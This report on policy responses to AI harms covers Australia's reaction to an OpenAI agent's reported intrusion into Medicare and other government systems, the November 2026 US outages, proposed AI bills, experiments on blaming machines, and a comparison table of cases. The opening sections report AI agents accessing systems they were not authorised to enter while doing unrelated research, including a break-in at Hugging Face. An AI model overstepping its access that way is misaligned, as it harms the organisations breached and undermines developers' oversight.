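OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, and it knew about the breach for at least 29 of those without telling the government. It then wrote to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), new Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and the government may impose a similar duty on AI companies whose products cause one.

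The first 54 days are harder to fix with a deadline, because OpenAI says it did not know about the breach until August. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the FBI knew about it.

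### What Australia has promised

By 24 September the breach was public and the government had begun an urgent review (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced his response on 10 November. He called the incident "completely unacceptable" but "minor in terms of direct implications" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He was concerned that a similar breach elsewhere might do more damage.

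The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and set out its plans:

- A dedicated regulator would enforce safety and security standards on every company that offers the most advanced AI models in Australia.
- Companies would have to let the government's AI Safety Institute check their models.
- They would also have to report incidents rapidly, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions.
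- The government would consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

These are plans for legislation in 2027, and the government has not yet said how large the penalties would be. Ten weeks after the breach became public, Australia had produced no binding response. The review was more cautious than the ministers. Its recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" making it mandatory.

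It is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, and says the intrusion was unintentional. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times, that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But a human hacker usually knows what they are doing, whereas OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending. The proposed offence would avoid this problem because it would depend on what the company did to prevent the harm instead of what it intended.

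Australian ministers had been calling for tighter AI rules before they knew of the breach, and two other federal inquiries into AI were already under way. The breach probably influenced the content of the plans more than the decision to legislate, since rapid reporting and criminal liability address the two most obvious problems in this case.

OpenAI was also easy to hold responsible, because it had admitted that its agent carried out the intrusions and Albanese could complain directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent had entered at least four government websites, and the premier of New South Wales said an agent had also accessed a state crime-research database.

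The government's own role received gentler treatment. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the breach had exposed a series of gaps in Australia's cyber defences. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders cannot check his claim because the government has published only the review's recommendations, a decision Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

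### Five days of outages

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed worldwide for nearly 24 hours. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time the next day, equipment became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide American flights between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped all takeoffs nationwide. Traffic resumed at 8:15 pm (Hanson 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

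*DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) put the number of cancelled flights at about 12,000. Assuming 100 passengers per flight, about 1.2 million people had to change their plans. On the Monday, JPMorgan Chase's systems failed for hours, and customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other large banks also reported problems.

The national halt to flights met Birkland's conditions for a focusing event about as well as the British exam results did. It was sudden and rare, it plainly did harm, and passengers learned of it at the same time as politicians. The main harm was lost time and money, though the news site Futurism reported that the Microsoft outage led to the poisoning of 15 hotel guests.

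### Was it AI?

When people said "AI caused the outages," they could mean any of three things. An AI system might have attacked the networks. Software written or altered by AI might have broken them. Or AI might have found so many security weaknesses that engineers broke the systems while rushing to fix them.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin made the second claim on Fox News on 16 November. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, meaning "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. His theory came from a technology contact he would not name. He said that programs that write code and fix themselves could set off a chain of changes that older systems cannot keep up with.

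In the same interview, Mullin said with "98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The first statement is compatible with his suggestion that AI caused the outages, because badly behaved code is not an attack. But if the failures were unrelated, a single explanation for all of them is less likely. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Mullin's remarks with the explanations from the organisations concerned.

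| Outage | Explanation given in November |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | An undetected software bug from July, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Flights | A flood of data on the FAA's network, which destabilised old equipment |
| Chase | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to an update released that day |

None of them blamed AI, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who was stranded in Newark partly because of the halt in flights, doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He had the same intuition as Mullin's contact, but it was only an intuition. Companies have reasons to blame an ordinary bug rather than give a more embarrassing explanation, but that is not evidence that AI was involved.

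The third claim has better-placed sources. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had also had an outage, told Congress that rushed updates caused the failures. A congressional official said AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities" and organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

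This account fits Chase best, because its trouble followed a same-day update, though that update may not have been a security repair. It fits Microsoft less well, since the company traced its bug to July. So the account could be right about some banks but wrong as a general explanation.

### The router

By 17 November, transport officials were blaming the flight disruptions on a router in Arkansas and work by L3Harris, the contractor that operates the FAA's communications network, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026). L3Harris was replacing the network's copper lines with fibre-optic ones.

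L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Messages then overloaded the network. The company has asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

Two days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the equipment was not defective. He blamed L3Harris's configuration and placement of the router. "This was our vendor's error," he said, though he admitted that the FAA had not supervised its contractors well enough. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that L3Harris had still not given the department its outage logs. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had failed when 68 earlier ones had not.

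The two accounts agree on most of the sequence but differ on who was responsible. An incompatibility would suggest that the manufacturer was at fault, and a bad configuration would suggest that L3Harris was. Senator Tammy Duckworth argued that aviation must stay safe "even if multiple components fail". By that standard, the FAA is at fault for running a network that one installation could bring down. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

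Neither account mentions AI. If they are broadly right, a rule for AI developers adopted in the week after the outages would have targeted the wrong industry, at least for the flights. The Katy crash carried the same risk of a misdirected rule, since the driver had overridden Tesla's software.

### What followed in Washington

Senators demanded an explanation within four days of the halt, and both houses of Congress scheduled hearings for the first week of December. Much of the Senate hearing concerned the cost of modernising air traffic control, for which Duffy wants another $50.1 billion on top of the $12.5 billion that Congress provided last year. In September, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had found that the FAA lacked a reliable estimate of the programme's full cost. Duffy disputed this and promised senators an estimate that week.

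The most visible failure of the month therefore gave new urgency to an existing modernisation programme. DeLeo and colleagues found the same pattern in many laws passed after disasters. Congress may well be right to spend the money, since everyone agrees that parts of the system are old, but a hearing and a funding request are not binding responses.

The proposals on AI itself are also some way from becoming law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models.

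- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create these powers without also setting binding federal safety standards for developers.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

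These proposals would do little about a misconfigured router, and it isn't obvious how they would apply if hurried repairs brought down the banks' systems. In that case, the developer whose model found the weaknesses would have done something useful. The banks that installed the repairs, or the companies that wrote the flawed software years earlier, would have made the mistakes.

The Medicare breach is closer to what the bills address, but not all of them would have caught it. The agent was an internal model, so a rule requiring approval before release might not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have been more likely to spot it, and the act's liability rule describes almost exactly this kind of incident. The resemblance does not prove that the Australian case prompted the American draft.

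The November outages cannot have prompted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Medicare breach is unlikely to have done so. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents that included records of safety incidents. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the inquiry had begun that summer, and the public did not learn of the breach until September. The subpoenas require the companies to answer but do not restrict what they build.

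On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call is not binding. It came ten days after the flights stopped, but the timing alone does not show that the stoppage prompted it.

### A harm with a known cause

The Australian breach has so far led to more definite plans for AI than the American outages, though it did less harm. Australia intends to create a regulator, even though its prime minister called the breach minor. The outages affected far more people, but those who wanted AI companies held accountable could not show that an AI company was responsible. In the same month, California barred Waymo from freeways within six days, in a case where nobody disputed whose cars had entered the construction zone.

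Evidence from two countries over a few weeks is weak support for a general rule. Australia's government already wanted to legislate, and the company at fault was foreign. In the United States, debate about AI is divided and investigators have not finished their work. Still, attribution explains better than visibility why a failure that stopped every departure in the country led to questions about routers and contractors.

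In Australia, attribution depended on the company responsible. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which found it by searching its own records. A developer that searches less carefully may never face the same criticism. Incident-reporting laws such as California's can punish a company for concealing an intrusion it knows about, but they cannot make it report one it has not noticed.

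## Experiments on how people judge harm done by machines

When people know which machine caused a harm, they still have to decide how bad it was and whom to blame. Psychologists study these judgments by giving participants short invented stories in which either a person or a machine causes the harm, then comparing the answers of the two groups.

A team led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people judge a crash more harshly if an automated system caused it. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that hiring discrimination outrages people less if an algorithm was responsible. These well-known results may help explain why physical AI harms move policy more than diffuse algorithmic ones. But neither team compared physical with non-physical harm, and other experiments suggest that both results depend heavily on the scenario participants are given.

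### A crash and a hiring decision

Liu's team described crashes of cars with driver assistance to participants. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that participants thought a crash was more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it than when the driver did. They also assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. The pattern was the same for injuries and deaths.

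Some of this gap may come from the wording. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that the stories attributed the automation's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction may sound worse than a lapse of attention. But Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More*, also found that the 284 participants in their experiment blamed an AI driver more than a human one. Participants blamed both drivers more when the victim died.

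Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies, most of which described an invented technology company that hires almost no women. Participants learned that this was because either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings in the first round of screening. In the second study, 770 people rated their anger, outrage and disgust from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human.

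The researchers report this gap as a Cohen's *d* of 0.42, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With a gap this size, a randomly chosen person who had read about the human would be more outraged than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62 percent of the time. The two groups therefore overlapped a great deal, and discrimination by an algorithm still made most people angry.

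Five replications gave estimates of the effect ranging from 0.26 to 0.80. The highest came from a sample of 122 people and the lowest from about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. Small samples give less reliable estimates, so the effect among the general public is probably near the lower end. In two of the eight studies, the gap became statistically significant only after the researchers added more participants. Adding participants this way can produce false positives, but the researchers had announced the additions in advance, and the results remained significant under a stricter test.

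### Motive and competence

Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference in outrage to perceived motive. Participants saw less prejudice in the algorithm than in the human, and the difference in outrage disappeared when the analysis controlled for this. The researchers then tested the explanation by varying what 783 people knew about the programmers.

| Who discriminated | Average outrage, from 1 to 7 |
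|---|---|
| A human | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its programmers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women well | 4.96 |

An algorithm with sexist makers caused as much outrage as a sexist person. So people look for a bad motive behind the harm a machine does, and are less angry when they can't find one.

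This may explain why crashes produce the opposite result. People don't think a car wanted to hit someone, so they judge the driver, human or computer, on skill and care, and they often expect more skill from a computer. If that is right, Liu's and Bigman's results differ more because one concerns competence and the other prejudice than because one harm is physical and the other is not. Robodebt's averaging of annual income, for example, was non-physical but was a plain calculation error. People might judge it more like a crash than like sexist hiring, though neither team tested such a case.

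### Outrage at the company or agency

Anger at an algorithm matters less for policy than anger at the organisation using it. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at a company before and after revealing discrimination in its hiring. Before the revelation, outrage was higher if the company screened applicants with an algorithm (24 points) than if it used a human (11 points). Afterwards it was 65 points with the algorithm and 60 with the human, which was not a significant difference. Using an algorithm reduced the rise in outrage, but the company did not end up facing less of it.

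In the eighth study, 225 men judged whether the company was legally liable. Support for liability averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a human had (*d* = 0.61). But the question concerned intentional discrimination, and the participants had read that the law required proof of intent, so they may have been applying the rule correctly. American employment law also allows some claims over practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, but the study did not cover those.

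*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge, a preregistered experiment from the Netherlands with 2,483 people (the predictions and analysis were fixed beforehand). Participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held an agency more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had, so an agency may escape some blame by buying its software.

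This does not strictly contradict Bigman's outrage result, because a person can feel less angry about an act and still hold the organisation responsible for it. Dutch participants may also have remembered the childcare benefits scandal. But an experiment on public bodies is more relevant to the welfare cases than one on a private employer, and this one does not support the idea that citizens hold governments less responsible when a computer made the decision.

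Among 155 Norwegian technology workers in Bigman's fifth study, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage gap. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told some of their 716 participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions, but this did not change their views. Public education about AI may therefore do little to close the gap.

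Most of these participants were bystanders, and the people an algorithm harms may react differently. In Bigman's British sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm that discriminated against women than by a person who did, while the difference among women was borderline. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) found in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* that members of groups protected by discrimination law responded more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would.

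### When the blame gap shrinks or reverses

Zhang and colleagues asked 206 people in Britain to judge six traffic incidents, each with three endings ranging from a near miss to a crash with injuries. They told half the participants that a computer with an impeccable safety record was driving, and the other half that an experienced human was. Participants blamed the computer more in five of the incidents, but blamed the human much more in the sixth, which involved a bus.

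A second experiment traced the reversal to foreseeability. People think humans are better than machines at reading a situation and anticipating trouble, so they blame a human more for missing a danger that had warning signs. On this account, people blame whichever driver fails at something they expected it to do well, rather than holding machines to a higher standard in every case.

The same approach may explain why results vary with whether a manoeuvre is legal. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law*, studied drivers who used their discretion, for example by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through. People blamed a self-driving car more than a human for the same illegal manoeuvre, but when the manoeuvre was legal, the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was.

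In some experiments, the gap in blame between humans and machines disappears. For *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham wrote stories in which a human and a machine acted independently in the same incident, on the road, in medicine or in war. They ran three studies with 628 people in total, and in the first two, participants put more blame on whoever broke the rules, whether human or machine. By contrast, the 198 participants in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* blamed machine drivers more than human drivers in both simple and complex situations.

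Results also change when human and machine share control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people mainly blamed the human, even after acknowledging that the driver had become less able to step in. Liu's stories made either the human or the automation solely responsible, but in this study both failed to prevent the crash, as is usually the case in real crashes with driver assistance. In Tempe, too, only the driver received a criminal penalty.

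The effect of describing a machine as a person also varies by setting. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) found that people considered a self-driving car's choice in an unavoidable accident less justifiable than the same choice by a human driver. Giving the car a name, Alina, and describing it as having a mind narrowed the gap. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm in human terms, people saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged overall.

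In a 2024 overview, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* described the evidence on blame for machines as mixed and strongly dependent on context. Later experiments fit that description. Liu's crash study alone does not show that people always react more strongly when software hurts someone.

### How much safer a machine has to be

Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, estimated how much safety people demand without asking them for a number. They asked 1,048 people in South Korea and China whether they would accept particular risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants were asked about human-driven traffic and the others about self-driving traffic. The researchers then worked out what level of risk a given share of each group would accept.

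Half of the Korean participants, for example, would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. Self-driving cars would therefore have to be about 4.5 times as safe (10 divided by 2.2) to be equally accepted. The researchers repeated this calculation for acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent and averaged the ratios.

| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
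|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 times as safe | 4.7 times as safe |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |

People in both countries demanded the largest safety margin for deaths, which the researchers summarise as four to five times as safe. But the Chinese participants wanted a larger margin for damaged property than for injuries, so the margin did not always rise with the severity of the harm. Waymo's reported injury-crash rate is less than a fifth of the human rate, which would meet either country's standard for injuries.

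These figures measure attitudes, and people tolerate more risk in practice. South Korea's road death rate was about 85 per million, more than eight times what half of the Korean participants said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans continue to drive. A person who calls a risk unacceptable in a survey may still put up with it when the technology is useful and familiar.

In a follow-up with 292 Chinese students, Liu and colleagues described a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car that was as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and lower trust explained this better than fear did. Greater familiarity might therefore lower the level of safety people demand, at least until a well-publicised failure damages trust again.

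### Dread and unfamiliar risks

The demand for extra safety fits an older body of research by the American psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, then looked for qualities that went together. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described two main groups of them:

- Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic, fatal or unfair in whom they harm.
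- Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

The more people dreaded something, the riskier they tended to think it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In one survey of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth.

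Slovic's findings support only part of the salience asymmetry. Fatal harms tend to inspire more dread than financial ones. But people greatly feared radiation and many chemicals, which are invisible and may take decades to make anyone ill, so a harm does not have to be visible to cause alarm. A wrongful fraud debt is also involuntary, unfair and hard to control, which are some of the qualities associated with dread. These surveys show which qualities people associate with each other, but they do not show that changing one quality would change how much regulation people want.

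Slovic also argued that an accident can have effects out of all proportion to its death toll if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to costly new rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. People can see a near miss by a new technology as the same kind of warning.

### Named victims

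In the best-known experiment on identifiable victims, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people a chance to donate money they had just earned. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much.

Later evidence for the identifiable victim effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 estimates of the effect and found an average correlation of 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. The effect was larger in some conditions, such as when the victim was a single child in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference.

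An average this small is a weak explanation for new laws, although one failed replication does not refute the whole literature. Most of the experiments also measured donations or willingness to help rather than support for regulation. Identifiable victims may still matter for reasons these experiments leave out. For example, their relatives can sue and testify, as the parents of Setzer and Raine did.

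### Repeated stories

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied what happens when such stories spread. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein argued that this habit can feed on itself:

1. A striking event makes a danger easy to recall, and people talk about it.
2. Others, who know little about the danger, take the talk as evidence that it is serious.
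3. Some people who have doubts keep quiet, because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant.
4. The apparent agreement brings more coverage, which makes the danger easier still to recall, and politicians come under pressure to act.

Activists, companies and officials can start or speed up such a cascade on purpose. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside buried chemical waste. They thought the alarm in the late 1970s went beyond the evidence of illness and helped bring about the 1980 federal law on cleaning up toxic sites.

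Love Canal was a slow leak with uncertain effects, so a diffuse harm can set off a cascade if residents and reporters give it a place and a story. The theory allows that the public is sometimes right, since repetition can draw attention to a danger officials have neglected. But it rests on case histories, where the effect of coverage is hard to separate from the effect of new evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of rare crashes makes self-driving cars seem more dangerous than they are, but their experiments did not vary the amount of coverage.

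### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a physical AI harm with a non-physical one of equal size to see which people more want the government to act on. A proper test would need at least four stories, one for each combination of cause (human or machine) and harm (physical or non-physical). The difficulty would be making the physical and non-physical harms equal in size.

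*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a common severity scale for different kinds of harm. Its third level, "substantial", includes 1 to 99 casualties, financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, and widespread or institutionalised discrimination. By the financial measure, Robodebt would rank above a crash that killed dozens of people. But the researchers gave respondents these equivalences as instructions for rating risks, so they are not evidence that experts or the public consider the harms equal.

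*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Research at the University of Zurich, which Neuroscience News reported in 2025, also found that people worried more about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about a future catastrophe.

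These results count against the idea that bodily harm moves people most, because extinction would be the largest physical harm possible and losing a job is not a physical harm. They aren't conclusive, because the warnings also differed in how near and how believable the danger seemed.

In all of this research, participants learned from the stories what had gone wrong and who or what had done it. In Bigman's studies, an audit had often already found the cause. This limits the findings, especially for diffuse harms. Dutch parents and Australian benefit recipients spent years trying to establish those facts, so an experiment that supplies them in a paragraph removes much of the disadvantage that diffuse harms have in practice.

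The participants were also mostly members of the public who answered once, with nothing at stake. Some researchers now use settings closer to an official decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asks mock jurors to consider the fault of the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI in four cases of harm from generative AI. But a juror decides one case on the evidence presented, while a legislator chooses which of many problems to take up, under pressure from voters, lobbyists and party leaders. None of these experiments measured whether a legislature passed a law or an agency used its powers.

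## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Real cases differ in many ways at once, while psychologists can vary one detail of a story at a time. But the cases show what agencies, courts and legislatures did. The delays in the table below run from public exposure to the first binding response.

| Case | People harmed | Kind of harm | Time to first binding response | First binding response | Identifiable victim | Agreed cause | Who could stop the system |
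|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | 1 killed | Physical | 8 days | State suspended testing | Yes | Largely | Arizona |
| Tesla Autopilot | At least 13 fatal crashes | Physical | More than 7 years | Recall | Yes | No | NHTSA, if it could show a defect |
| Cruise | 1 seriously hurt | Physical | 22 days | State suspended driverless permits | Yes, by story | Yes | California DMV |
| Waymo on freeways | None | Risk of physical harm | 6 days | State barred the cars from freeways | No | Yes | California DMV |
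| Waymo and school buses | None | Risk of physical harm | About 2 months | Recall | No | Yes | NHTSA, if it could show a defect |
| Companion chatbots | Several deaths alleged | Physical | Under 7 months | New York law | Yes | No | Nobody without a new law or a lawsuit |
| English exam grades | About 184,000 students | Lost opportunity | 4 days | Regulator had grades reissued | Yes | Yes | Ofqual and ministers |
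| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised parents | Money, discrimination | About 13 months | Court ruling on repayments | Yes | Partly | The government itself, or a court |
| MiDAS | About 44,000 false findings | Money, reputation | About 2½ years | State law on fraud findings | Yes | Yes | The agency itself, or a court |
| Robodebt | More than 430,000 | Mostly money | Almost 3 years | Federal Court declaration | Yes | Yes, though ministers denied it | The government itself, or a court |
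| Horizon | More than 900 convicted | Mostly liberty, money, reputation | Almost 10 years | High Court ruling on contracts | Yes | Not until 2019 | The Post Office itself, or a court |
| SyRI | Unknown | Privacy | No clear starting date | Court ruled against the law | No | Yes | The government itself, or a court |
| Medicare breach | None known | Unauthorised access | None after ten weeks | None | No | Yes | No AI regulator |
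| November 2026 outages | More than a million | Mostly time and money | None after three weeks | None | No | No | The FAA, for flights |

Eleven cases have a measurable delay. The median delay was about six weeks in the six cases that involved physical harm or the risk of it, and about two and a half years in the five that were mainly non-physical. The raw figures therefore support the salience asymmetry.

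The medians depend on some debatable choices. If the Waymo count starts with the first construction-zone incidents in May 2026, the response took almost six months instead of six days. The Michigan count could end when the state switched off its automatic fraud findings, which happened within months of the first television reports and long before the legislature acted. With both changes, the median is about four months for physical harms and 13 months for diffuse ones, a much smaller gap than before.

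### Physical injury and suddenness

The Tempe crash is the best evidence that injury leads governments to act. Arizona acted eight days after one woman died, and there was no sign that Uber had misled anyone about the crash. The Cruise suspension is weaker evidence because the DMV also objected to what the company had left out of its account.

The exam grades and the Tesla crashes are the hardest cases to explain by injury. The disappointing grades drew a response in four days, while the deaths on Autopilot took more than seven years to draw one. Injury was therefore neither necessary for a fast response nor enough to produce one. It may still affect how strong a response is, since Cruise lost its driverless permits and Waymo lost only freeway driving.

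Suddenness explains the exam grades much better. Hundreds of thousands of people learned of the harm on one morning, and ministers had no time to deal with them separately. But the halt to American flights in November 2026 was just as sudden, and three weeks later there was still no binding response, though one could yet come. Tesla's record shows another limit, because every crash was sudden while the pattern took years to emerge. The policy response seems to depend on whether most of the harm arrives at once.

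### Named victims and traceable causes

American legislators responded more to the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine than to OpenAI's estimate that over a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. The chatbot cases are therefore the best support for the named-victim explanation.

Horizon is the strongest evidence against the idea that named victims move policy. *Computer Weekly* named several sub-postmasters in 2009, and it took almost ten years for a court to rule in their favour. The case also gives the idea some support, since the television drama about Alan Bates hastened the mass acquittal, but by then the High Court had already confirmed the software's errors. A named victim seems to help much more once outsiders accept that the person is telling the truth.

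The Post Office Horizon case is also the best evidence that a traceable cause leads to action, because the courts began quashing convictions a year after the High Court ruled on the software. Robodebt fits this explanation worst, because the government kept averaging incomes for almost three years after newspapers had exposed the error.

A larger set of cases also raises doubts about whether incidents draw more responses when blame is easy to assign. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, 48 of which had at least one report that the editors had tagged as a response. Blame should have been easy to assign when the same known organisation had both built and used the system, but such entries made up 45 percent of the total and only 33 percent of those with responses. Entries where nobody knew who had built or used the system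 made up 9.4 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with responses.

Most of the anonymous cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In one, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude pictures of classmates in 2023. Parents organised, a 14-year-old victim lobbied in Washington, and members of Congress from both parties reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws partly because the victims had no one to hold responsible under existing ones. In May 2025 a federal law made it a crime to publish such images without consent. This was a strong response to a harm that was not physical but had sympathetic, identifiable victims.

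These figures do not refute the explanation, though. The 29 percent is only 14 of 48 incidents. The editors meant to tag official replies from companies, but 97 percent of the tagged reports did not meet that definition, and many recorded what victims or legislators said. The percentages therefore measure public reaction more than binding acts.

### Permits, recalls and political weight

California's two decisions on robotaxis support the idea that existing powers matter most. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in six days, although there was no injury or named victim. NHTSA faced a similar repeated fault around school buses and was still asking months later whether the recall had worked.

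Tesla fits the usual version of this explanation least well, because NHTSA had the power to seek a recall throughout those seven years. But a state can suspend a permit and leave the company to show that its cars are safe, whereas NHTSA has to prove a defect first. The Tesla delay therefore suggests a narrower explanation, that agencies respond quickly when they can act before proving their case.

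Existing powers may also come from earlier physical harm. Governments license aircraft and medicines largely because both have killed people, and California's permits for driverless cars follow the same approach. If so, injuries moved policy decades ago, and agencies can act quickly today as a result. But governments also license banks, whose failures cost people money. They could require permits for fraud-detection systems too, though the Netherlands has not done so even after the childcare benefits scandal.

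The last explanation is political weight. *Global priority for the care of orphans and other vulnerable children* summarises research that found a problem gets more attention when it affects people who have political power and whom society views sympathetically, and when it looks simple to solve. The English exam grades case met all these conditions, while the case of Australians accused of owing benefit debts met none.

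SyRI counts against this explanation, because the government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods and still lost in court. Judges can rule in favour of unpopular victims, though somebody has to bring the case. Explaining outcomes by political weight also risks circular reasoning, because an observer who judges a group's weight by how the government eventually treated it will always find that weight mattered. Sub-postmasters looked powerful in January 2024, when every party wanted to help them, but they had held the same respectable position in their towns in 2009, when it did little to help them.

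### How people argue over causes

Whether a case has an "agreed cause" depends partly on politics. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted as Stone 2022), the American political scientist Deborah Stone described how each side in a political dispute presents its account of the cause as the true one, while the sides also argue over who had control and who should bear the burden. She sorted these accounts into four types. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives examples of two of them: a hurricane for the accidental type, and a company that puts profit ahead of controlling pollution for the intentional type.

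| Type of cause | Meaning | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody was in control | Boris Johnson blaming a "mutant algorithm" |
| Intentional | Someone meant to cause the harm | The Post Office accusing sub-postmasters of theft |
| Mechanical | A machine, or people acting like one, carried out what someone had designed | Critics blaming Robodebt's averaging rule |
| Inadvertent | Someone acted deliberately but did not foresee the result, or was careless | Tesla blaming inattentive drivers |

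Organisations that run a faulty system usually prefer to place the cause elsewhere. The Post Office blamed dishonest managers and Tesla blamed drivers. Johnson's phrase made the grading model sound like a freak of nature. The people harmed tend to say that the system did what its designers built it to do, because that traces the harm to whoever chose the design.

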